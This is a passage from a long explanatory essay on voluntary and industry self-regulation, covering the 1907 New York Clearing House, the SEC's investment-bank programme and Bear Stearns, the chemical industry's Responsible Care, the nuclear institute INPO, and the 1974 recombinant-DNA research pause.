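A 25% reserve also did not ensure that members could pay depositors in full on demand. On 26 October the Clearing House banks limited how much of a deposit customers could withdraw in cash. New York's trusts never collectively imposed such a limit, despite their losses. Members' depositors were safer than the trusts' depositors, but for some weeks many of them could not get all their money.

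In Chicago, by contrast, the larger trusts belonged to the clearing house, and three of the six men on its governing committee were trust presidents. The clearing house considered a cash requirement like New York's but never adopted it. It had a full-time examiner, whom it had decided to appoint after a chain of local banks collapsed in 1905. During the panic, demand deposits fell by 6% at Chicago's trusts and 7% at its national banks, and none of them failed. Tallman and Moen attribute much of the difference from New York to the trusts' membership. Depositors knew that the clearing house would support the trusts, and it had enough information about them to do so.

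The comparison is imperfect because Chicago's trusts generally held more cash than New York's, and New York's banks and trusts were more exposed to falling share prices. Still, it suggests that New York's bankers made a mistake in 1903. They insisted on a reserve ratio that the trusts could escape by leaving, and lost the chance to inspect them. Admitting the trusts on easier terms, with an examiner and a gradual rise in reserves, might have left the city safer. But the banks had a fair complaint, since they would have been promising to rescue competitors that made more money by holding less cash.

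The bankers' conduct in October also showed the trusts that the threat of exclusion from emergency support was not entirely credible. Moen and Tallman report that the economic historian Elmus Wicker argued the Clearing House should have organised help before Knickerbocker closed, but they find its hesitation unsurprising, because members would have risked their own money on companies they could not assess. Soon afterwards, the bankers lent to trusts when they saw that further failures would hurt everyone. A trust that expected such loans could treat the loss of emergency support as a small risk.

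### The public institutions that followed

In January 1908 the Clearing House made the 25% reserve a written rule for all its members and offered trusts full membership if they held the same reserve. Trusts rejoined in 1911. Meanwhile, the state raised trusts' required cash reserve to 15%. Philadelphia's clearing house hired its first examiner in 1909. It barred him from working for any bank within 250 miles for five years after he left, so he had no reason to be lenient in the hope of a job.

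Congress passed the Aldrich-Vreeland Act in 1908, which let national banks issue emergency currency, and in 1913 it created the Federal Reserve, a central bank that could lend to banks in a panic. Moen and Tallman argue that New York's leading bankers came to support a central bank after 1907 because of the trusts. The Clearing House had coped with earlier panics because they mainly struck its own members. Stillman had told the banker Paul Warburg in 1903 to leave the system alone, but during the 1907 panic he asked for Warburg's paper on central banking.

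Even then, only national banks had to join the Federal Reserve. State-chartered banks and trust companies could choose whether to join, and many stayed out. Congress did not extend the Federal Reserve's reserve requirements to all deposit-taking institutions until 1980.

A limit on banks alone also failed to restrain borrowing for the stock market in the late 1920s. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1928, and in February 1929 it pressed its member banks to stop financing speculation. Its statistics show that banks' loans to stockbrokers fell from about $2.6 billion at the end of 1927 to $1.9 billion in early October 1929. But loans from other lenders, including industrial companies and foreigners, rose from about $1.8 billion to $6.6 billion, so the total nearly doubled. According to *Outside Lending in the NYC Call Loan Market* (Moen and Tallman, 2014), lending by trusts and out-of-town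 banks had also weakened the large New York banks' influence over this market before 1907, though on a smaller scale. When share prices collapsed in late October 1929, the new lenders hurried to get their money back, and New York's banks replaced part of it by lending brokers about $1 billion more within a week.

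## Investment-bank leverage under the SEC's voluntary programme, 2004 to 2008

The New York Clearing House set a minimum amount of cash for its members to hold. About a century later, America's five largest independent investment banks accepted limits meant to guard against a different danger, that their assets would lose too much value for them to repay their debts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, set the limits, but no American law required the banks to accept them. One of the five, Bear Stearns, was still within its limits in the week it collapsed in March 2008.

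### How leverage magnifies a loss

Leverage measures how much a firm owns for each dollar of its owners' money:

leverage = assets ÷ equity

Equity is what the owners would have left after the firm repaid its debts. Suppose an investment bank has $10 billion of equity, borrows $320 billion and buys $330 billion of assets. Its leverage is 33 to 1. If the assets lose 3% of their value, or $9.9 billion, almost all the equity is gone. The percentage fall in asset values that would eliminate a firm's equity is 1 divided by its leverage, so a firm at 12 to 1 could survive a fall of just over 8%.

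A much smaller loss can also force the bank to sell assets. After a 1% fall in the value of its assets, it has $326.7 billion of assets and $6.7 billion of equity, so its leverage is 49 to 1. To get back to 33 to 1 without raising new equity, it would have to sell about $106 billion of assets, nearly a third of the total. If other firms are selling similar assets, prices fall again. *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviews research suggesting that such sales may have deepened the financial crisis. The regulators and market participants GAO interviewed disagreed about whether they had seen these spirals of sales and falling prices.

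### The private codes that came first

In the 1990s the SEC set capital rules for broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. It had no similar control over the holding companies that owned them, or over sister companies that traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). After the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, GAO urged the SEC to use a new power to collect information about these businesses. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that nearly a third of the firms required to file this information had not done so, and that SEC staff had examined the filings of only six of the 146 firms in depth.

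Securities firms wrote their own codes. In 1995 six of the largest, calling themselves the Derivatives Policy Group, agreed to report regularly to regulators on their derivatives businesses and to estimate possible losses and compare them with their capital, but they did not accept a minimum level of capital. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed in 1998, and a few months later 12 large banks and securities firms formed the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group. The group recommended better ways for a firm to judge the risks of its borrowers and trading partners. It also explained that leverage makes a loss of funding more dangerous, and Bear Stearns ran into roughly this problem nine years later. Nobody could penalize a firm that ignored the recommendations.

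### Why five firms opted in

The main pressure to join the SEC's programme came from a European Union directive, which required American securities groups to show that a US regulator supervised the whole group, or face significant restrictions on their European business. In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which gave them such a supervisor. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley had all joined by the end of November 2005. Joining also gave them a more favourable way to calculate their broker-dealers' capital.

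In return, each firm let the SEC inspect the holding company's books, reported regularly on its finances and agreed to keep to three main measures:

- The whole group's capital would be at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, under the international Basel standards for banks.
- The firm would warn the SEC if its broker-dealer's capital, before deductions for risk, fell below $5 billion.
- The holding company would keep enough cash and easily sold securities to last a year without unsecured loans. Under a 2006 agreement with the British regulator, this meant a pool of at least $10 billion, or $5 billion for Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five.

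The programme set no limit on leverage.

### How the firms' own models set the numbers

Under the SEC's ordinary rule, a broker-dealer calculating its capital subtracts a fixed percentage of the value of its securities, called a haircut, to allow for possible losses. Firms in the programme could calculate haircuts with their own models instead. A fixed haircut of 15% on $1 billion of shares, for example, would use up $150 million of capital. If a firm's model produced a haircut of 5%, the firm would need only $50 million, and could hold three times as many shares with the same capital.

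Risk weights had a similar effect on the 10% ratio. The bank with $330 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity has a leverage of 33 to 1. If all its equity counts as capital and its assets carry an average risk weight of 25%, its risk-weighted assets are $82.5 billion and its ratio is 12.1%, so it passes. Weighting assets by risk is sensible in principle, since a government bond is safer than a risky mortgage, but the ratio is then only as reliable as the risk estimates.

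SEC staff said they had allowed for this by adding fixed-percentage charges that came to several times the model-based ones, but they still needed the models to be roughly right. Firms commonly used value at risk, an estimate of the largest loss they should expect over a given period at a given probability. At Bear Stearns, traders and risk managers used different models, so the figure reported to the SEC did not match the risk the traders thought they were taking. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the company used value at risk more for reporting to regulators than for running its business.

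### What the SEC could do about a shortfall

A firm had to notify the SEC if its capital ratio fell below 10% or if it expected this to happen. SEC staff told GAO that they would then have required the firm to take remedial action. The situation arose only once, at a firm that later restored its ratio.

Officials disagreed about whether 10% was a limit. The Inspector General's auditors called it a requirement. SEC staff replied that the firms only had to report the ratio, and that falling below 10% triggered certain duties but did not necessarily break a rule.

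The auditors and SEC staff also disagreed about what the SEC could do while a firm's capital ratio was above 10%. The auditors found no sign that the staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise more equity before March 2008, and concluded that the staff had acted as if they had no mandate to do so. The staff answered that they had always believed they could make a firm raise capital or shrink its business, because the SEC could attach new conditions to the firm's special treatment. If the staff were right, they had this power throughout 2007 but did not use it.

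### Bear Stearns met its targets and ran out of money

Bear Stearns dealt heavily in mortgage-backed securities. In June 2007 two hedge funds it managed collapsed after losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that the company was short of cash, and lenders stopped renewing even loans secured on high-quality collateral. On 14 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York made an emergency loan to Bear Stearns through JPMorgan Chase, which agreed two days later to buy the company.

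According to its own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate, Bear Stearns had more capital than the programme required throughout that week. It had also raised its pool of liquid assets from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, more than four times its minimum. The SEC had designed the liquidity measure assuming that a firm might lose its unsecured loans for a year but could always borrow against good collateral. By November 2006, Bear Stearns had developed its own more realistic 60-day test, which did not assume that secured loans would always be available.

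Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, called Bear Stearns well capitalized and blamed its collapse on a loss of confidence. The auditors thought thin capital might itself have made lenders unwilling to lend. Their explanation seems more complete. At leverage of about 33 to 1, overvaluing its assets by about 3% would have been enough to erase the firm's capital. Lenders had good reason to be nervous if they even suspected such an error, and by then few people could value mortgage securities precisely.

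### The warnings SEC staff had

SEC staff knew about many of these weaknesses. Before Bear Stearns joined the programme, they knew its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded its own internal limits, but they made no effort to restrict them. They also knew its leverage was high and did not ask it to borrow less. In early 2006 they believed the company was still adjusting its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, when outsiders would see the figures.

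Bear Stearns' risk managers were short of staff and specialised in derivatives while the company was moving further into mortgages. They sat at the same desk as the traders whose risks they were supposed to check. Key people left at critical times, and the company did not finish a necessary review of its mortgage models before the subprime crisis began. In 2006, SEC staff saw from trouble at one of its subsidiaries the kinds of risk that would soon hit the American mortgage market, but they did not make the company test itself against a collapse in that market.

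The programme had only about 25 staff before the collapse, with a team of three monitoring each firm. The SEC approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before its inspectors had finished checking them. In 2007 Cox moved responsibility for inspections from one SEC office to another, and nobody followed up some earlier findings because each office thought that was the other's job. The rule also required outside auditors to check each firm's risk controls, but SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do it.

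The SEC Office of Inspector General did not claim that any of these failures caused the collapse. The staff complained that its auditors had relied on informal notes, had not interviewed Bear Stearns' managers and had judged the programme with hindsight. They compared their work to building a ten-foot levee where international standards required eight feet, and then facing a fifteen-foot surge. The comparison is fair for the liquidity pool, which went beyond the Basel standards, but it doesn't explain why the staff failed to act on problems they knew about. The staff also accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to them.

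### Did the 2004 rule lift a 12-to-1 cap?

Many accounts of the crisis are wrong about both the 2004 rule and the companies it covered. They claim that the rule removed a cap of 12 to 1 and let the investment banks' leverage rise above 30. Lee Pickard, a former head of the SEC division that regulated broker-dealers, made an early version of this claim in *American Banker* in August 2008.

The old rule let a broker-dealer choose between two tests. Under the first, its debts could not exceed 15 times its net capital, and it had to alert regulators at 12 times. Under the second, available since 1975, it needed net capital of at least 2% of certain sums connected with its customers' accounts, mainly what customers owed it. SEC staff wrote that the five firms' broker-dealers already used the second test, as did most other large ones, so the 12-times threshold did not apply to them before 2004.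 Both tests covered only the broker-dealer. The 33-to-1 leverage ratio is for the holding company, and it compares assets with equity rather than debts with net capital.

GAO likewise reported that neither the holding companies nor their broker-dealers faced an explicit leverage limit of this simple kind before or after the SEC created the programme. The economist Andrew Lo, who reviewed 21 books on the crisis in 2012, also rejected the claim. GAO's year-end figures for four of the firms show how high leverage had been years earlier:

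| Assets ÷ equity | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 29.3 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 23.3 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

Three of the four firms had higher leverage at the end of 1998 than at the end of 2006. But leverage rose at all four between 2004 and 2007, and the rule may have contributed a little, because smaller haircuts left room for larger holdings. SEC staff told GAO that the firms generally had not used that room, and that most of their leverage came from secured lending and borrowing with customers and trading partners. Officials at one firm said its haircuts had fallen but attributed its growth to market conditions. The SEC staff and the firm's officials both had reason to play down the rule's effect.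 At Merrill Lynch, losses in 2007 also reduced equity, which raises leverage even if a firm borrows nothing more.

A better criticism is that the SEC set up a new programme for highly leveraged firms and chose not to limit their leverage. Its reason was that a leverage limit treats every asset on the balance sheet as equally risky, which encourages firms to move assets off the balance sheet, where the limit doesn't count them. That is a drawback, but a firm would have found it much harder to lower its leverage by adjusting a model.

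### Was the programme's voluntary status to blame?

On 15 September 2008 Lehman Brothers announced that it would file for bankruptcy, and Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Six days later the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies under its supervision. None of the five firms now needed the SEC's programme, and Cox ended it on 26 September. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the programme's mandate was weakened because firms could withdraw whenever they liked. In his response to the audit, he added that Congress had never given any agency explicit authority over these holding companies.

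Cox's explanation would account for the deference that the auditors found, since a regulator that needs its volunteers to stay has a reason to be lenient with them. But the audit does not report that any firm threatened to leave, and firms had a reason to stay, because any firm without another group-wide supervisor would have faced the European restrictions again. Cox was also defending his agency, and a lack of legal power reflected less badly on it than a failure to use the influence it had.

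Compulsory supervision did not reliably work better. Citigroup's broker-dealer was in the same programme, but the Federal Reserve supervised the whole group and had legal power over it. Citigroup still needed $45 billion of government capital by the end of 2008. GAO found that large banks and broker-dealers had generally held more than the minimum capital before the crisis, and that many had used risk models that badly underestimated some of their exposures. The case is therefore weak evidence that firms behave worse under voluntary supervision than under compulsory supervision, and much stronger evidence that a firm can fully comply with a limit and still fail if the limit measures the wrong thing or relies heavily on the firm's own estimates.

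A statute would still have helped in some ways. In July 2008 Cox asked Congress for power to set capital and liquidity standards for investment banks, restrict a weakening firm's operations and make it sell parts of its business. With those powers, the SEC could have acted without first arguing about whether a firm had agreed to such measures. It is unclear whether the SEC would have used them on Bear Stearns in 2006, when profits were high and the firm was meeting its targets.

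Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies, accepting mandatory supervision in return for more secure access to Federal Reserve lending. They also became subject to a leverage limit, which the SEC had declined to impose. Bank holding companies generally needed capital of at least 4% of their assets, or about one dollar for every 25 dollars of assets, regardless of the risk their models estimated. Citigroup had been subject to the same rule, but it had kept tens of billions of dollars of assets off its balance sheet in separate investment vehicles. It took those assets back in December 2007, when the vehicles could no longer fund themselves.

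## Two industry safety schemes in chemicals and nuclear power

The SEC, a government agency, ran the investment banks' programme, but America's chemical makers and nuclear utilities each set up a private safety scheme after a disaster. These schemes set standards for running a plant but don't cap how much a company may build or sell, so they are evidence about enforcement, not about whether firms will accept limits on their growth. Comparing them is useful because the chemical companies at first graded themselves, while the nuclear utilities let an institute inspect them.

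### Responsible Care and its codes

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which unfavourable opinion of chemical companies rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little by itself to protect its name.

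Canada's chemical industry introduced a code of conduct called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count versions of it in 45 countries by 2000. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, emergencies and customers' handling of chemicals.

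The codes listed what members had to manage but set no targets. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider checked. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the codes, partly because competition law restricts the penalties that rivals may impose on each other.

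Supporters thought gentler pressure might be enough. They expected that chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, and that companies would learn at the association's meetings how to cut pollution more cheaply. Sceptics expected careless companies to join because membership would make them look as responsible as everyone else.

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested these predictions with data from the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

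Pounds of emissions are a poor measure of harm, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and compared that with what the plant reported. If similar paint factories typically emit 1,000 weighted units and one emits 1,300, that factory is dirty for its type. A company improves on this measure only if it cleans up faster than its peers.

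Companies that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 polluted more than non-members of similar size and type, and they improved more slowly over the next six years. But when King and Lenox compared the same companies before and after they joined or left, they found no significant effect. Few companies changed status in those years, so this test could easily have missed an effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care did harm, and more confident that it had not helped. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction without having done any better than companies outside the scheme.

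The study could not fully rule out that companies joined because they found pollution unusually hard to cut, which would make the scheme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at a given plant. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the scheme too. But that pressure would not itself change what the Louisiana plant emits.

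Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the scheme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing between three and four years of progress. The estimate depends on the New Jersey pressure having no direct effect in Louisiana. If Dow responded by moving its dirtiest production south, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to Responsible Care. The researchers planned statistical checks on this kind of assumption, but such checks cannot fully establish that it holds. Still, neither study found that members cut their pollution faster. The sceptics' explanation is plausible, because a company that faces less criticism after joining has less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

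### Accidents and outside certification

The same two economists got a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the scheme, estimated that membership prevented 0.66, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The true effect could be anywhere in that range, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

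Accidents and pollution probably differ because of whom they harm. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas neighbours breathe most of the pollution the plant emits. A company that learns how to prevent explosions at an association meeting therefore has good reason to use the advice even if nobody checks. In the earlier inequality, the private gain *B* is larger for accident prevention, so the scheme could work with almost no sanction.

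By 2002 the association had begun to reform. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to King and Lenox's research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, the association required outside certification for all of Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King claims some credit, citing a federal report on his research's role in improving the scheme.

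Later evidence has been disappointing. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

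The most likely reason is that certifiers checked management systems, so a company with unambitious targets could still pass, much as Facebook's privacy controls satisfied PwC. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, nobody can tell how much of that cut the scheme caused.

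### How the nuclear institute inspects and ranks plants

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every American company that ran a nuclear power plant joined. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard study of INPO, is based on well over 100 interviews. He describes appalling safety practices before the accident and presents INPO as a powerful force for change afterwards.

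INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two. The team includes people from other utilities, who can tell when a local manager is passing off a bad habit as normal practice. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, checks whether the plant has fixed problems from earlier visits, and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

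The public does not see the ratings, but INPO's president presented them to chief executives at an annual industry meeting. An executive whose plant scored 5 therefore had to face others whose businesses depended on that plant avoiding an accident. The chemical association also tried to embarrass laggards in front of their peers, but it relied on companies' accounts of themselves.

Insurance gives INPO's findings more weight. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual owned by the utilities it insures, so they all share the cost of a damaged reactor. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Utilities have little choice of insurer. Federal rules require them to insure their plants, and Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes the rating agency AM Best as saying that NEIL covers essentially the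 whole American market. A utility that left INPO would therefore put its insurance at risk, whereas New York's trust companies could leave the Clearing House and keep taking deposits.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can fine a utility or shut its plant. INPO can do neither.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. It was a test case for an industry scheme because its managers knew INPO's views and for years did little about the underlying problem. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president, Austin (1988), later forwarded the letter to the NRC.

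In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found performance declining at Peach Bottom. They told the company's chief executive, James Everett, that managers were unwilling to correct poor work and that the plant's staff thought headquarters would not support them if they tried. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low", sent a second letter because the company's managers had been so defensive at the exit meeting, and met Everett and Austin privately the following April. The company started two improvement programmes, and the plant's rating improved to 4 in the autumn of 1986.

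The NRC had also seen problems at the plant. One of its inspectors saw an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and by June 1986 it had imposed four fines involving errors by plant staff. Its chairman met Everett in November 1986 to express concern, but neither the fines nor the meeting stopped the decline.

A report from people working inside the plant led to its shutdown. Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the agency ordered the company to shut down the running reactor and keep both units closed. Staff later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

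INPO's inspectors had identified weak supervision more than two years earlier but had not discovered the sleeping. Operators can stay awake while a visiting team is watching. The engineers saw much more because they worked every shift, and were willing to go over the company's head.

### What INPO added after the shutdown

The company now needed the NRC's permission to restart. In August 1987 it submitted a recovery plan that laid much of the blame on the plant. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the company's basic approach had not changed, so any improvement was unlikely to last. In September INPO rated Peach Bottom 5 again. When INPO's team presented further criticisms in October, Everett asked why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

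INPO still had trouble getting information. In December the company refused to let INPO read the records of an internal investigation into the sleeping. Pate had to insist in a long telephone call that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. The company eventually let one INPO manager read the records at its headquarters.

In his January letter, Pate bypassed the two top executives and told the board that no one at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable, and that operators at Peach Bottom and elsewhere would conclude that the company had made scapegoats of its staff. In a separate letter to Everett, he asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Everett was still chief executive on 12 February, when he signed part of Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). He and Austin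 retired in March.

INPO's letter probably hastened their departure, but the company was already in deep trouble when it arrived. In October, the NRC had put off further review of the recovery plan because the plan did not explain how the company would find and fix its own problems. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the company estimated that the shutdown cost it $58 million in 1987. The NRC later fined it only $1.25 million. The losses from the shutdown gave the board reason to listen to anyone who could explain how to reopen the plant.

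INPO still influenced what the company changed. In its letter, INPO demanded consequences for senior management. According to the agency's report, the company revised its restart plan in April partly in response to the new leadership and INPO's recommendations. The NRC approved a restart in 1989, about two years after the order.

King and Lenox write that INPO has twice disclosed its assessments to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Peach Bottom does not fit that account because it was shut down more than nine months before the letter. The case is better evidence that INPO could influence a plant's recovery than that it could shut down a dangerous plant.

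The insurer's role is harder to judge. In November 1984, Philadelphia Electric told INPO to send NEIL every evaluation of its reactors, because NEIL had made this a condition of insurance. NEIL was therefore entitled to see the first rating of 5 more than a year before the shutdown. Pate's letter mentions no threat to cancel the company's cover or raise its premium, though NEIL may have acted privately. At Peach Bottom, insurance clearly created another way for information to leave the company, but there is no sign that it changed the company's behaviour before the NRC intervened.

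### Why INPO had more influence over its members

Companies in both industries knew that an accident at one could hurt them all. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust or think inherently unsafe. A shared reputation thus gives companies a good reason to found a scheme, but it does not stop a member from leaving the hard work to others.

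Nuclear utilities had more at stake in one another's conduct than chemical companies did. There were only a few dozen of them, and they shared an insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must also contribute if damages from an accident exceed the responsible plant's liability insurance. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum contribution from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. Most American chemical companies, by contrast, did not belong to Responsible Care, and a member that spent heavily on cleaner production could lose sales to nonmembers.

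Utilities could also afford safety more easily. Most were local monopolies in the 1980s, and state regulators generally let them recover reasonable costs through electricity bills. A careful utility rarely lost customers to a careless one. INPO therefore did not have to overcome the problem that ruined the Clearing House's influence over the trusts, and its success is weaker evidence about industries where rivals can take customers.

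INPO also inspected plants, so its teams could contradict a chief executive who thought his plant was doing well, as they did at Peach Bottom. The chemical association originally had only the chief executive's signed report. Inspection also makes a penalty easier to justify, because other members and the regulator can see the evidence for it.

The NRC could close a nuclear plant, so a utility that ignored its peers in INPO risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, which examines Responsible Care, likewise suggests that voluntary compliance by most companies may depend on coercing the few that would otherwise free-ride. The chemical industry also had regulators, but they enforced pollution laws, and no agency was prepared to close a plant for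 neglecting the association's codes.

INPO's secrecy is the hardest part of its design to defend. Utilities speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish what they hear, and the exit meetings at Peach Bottom were blunt. But people living near the plant did not know that INPO had given it the lowest rating. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports that a public-interest group had first requested in 1984, reasoning that disclosure might discourage INPO from sharing such reports voluntarily. By contrast, King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's weakness only because the government published every plant's emissions.

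### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

American reactors became more reliable after Three Mile Island. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. INPO encouraged utilities to reduce these shutdowns and spread advice on how to do it, so it very likely deserves some of the credit.

Nobody can say how much INPO reduced emergency shutdowns, because all the utilities joined at about the same time, leaving no comparable American reactors outside INPO to serve as a control group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem in explaining why they studied Responsible Care instead of a scheme that covers nearly a whole industry. Over the same years, the NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms, and utilities gained experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. Either change could have reduced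 emergency shutdowns without INPO.

Rees's interviews help with this problem, since managers can explain why they changed a practice. They are weaker evidence of how much safer the change made the plant, and people who helped build INPO had reason to think well of it. Inspections by both INPO and the NRC could also miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years, during which both bodies had inspected the plant.

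## Research pauses and customer screening in biology

Biological dangers are much harder to contain than nuclear reactors, which inspectors can find and regulators can close. Bacteria and viruses copy themselves, and nobody can recall a virus's genetic sequence once it is published. In 2002 researchers in New York State made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA, without a sample of the virus. Scientists have twice agreed to pause certain experiments, in 1974 and 2012, and both pauses held, as far as anyone knows. Companies that make DNA to order have refused some customers for much longer than either pause lasted, but a customer refused by one company can try another that does not screen customers.

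### The recombinant-DNA pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) warned that the new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects.

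The letter was published in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Its eleven signatories, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two inventors of the main technique, promised to defer two types of experiment and asked scientists everywhere to do the same. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. The signatories asked only that scientists weigh work with other animal DNA carefully before starting it.

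Because the signatories defined the limit by type of experiment, a biologist could tell before starting whether it applied. Nobody had to measure the danger, which would have been impossible because the risk, as they admitted, was potential and not demonstrated. The pause had no end date and would last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had resolved some of the open questions. To help with this, the signatories asked for an international meeting early the next year and for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

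Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so we know only that no violation came to light. The claim is still believable, because academic biologists make their careers by publishing, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed the violation. They also had less reason to break the moratorium because their rivals had stopped too and most of the field remained open to all of them. The pause also didn't stop anyone from preparing to make money from the technique, and Stanford University applied for a patent on it that November.

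### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The National Library of Medicine puts attendance at 150 scientists, plus lawyers and others, while Time's *Doomsday* counts 134 scientists. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits.

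The pause therefore lasted about seven months for most of the deferred work. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates the pause from 1974 to 1976, presumably because NIH did not issue its full guidelines until June 1976.

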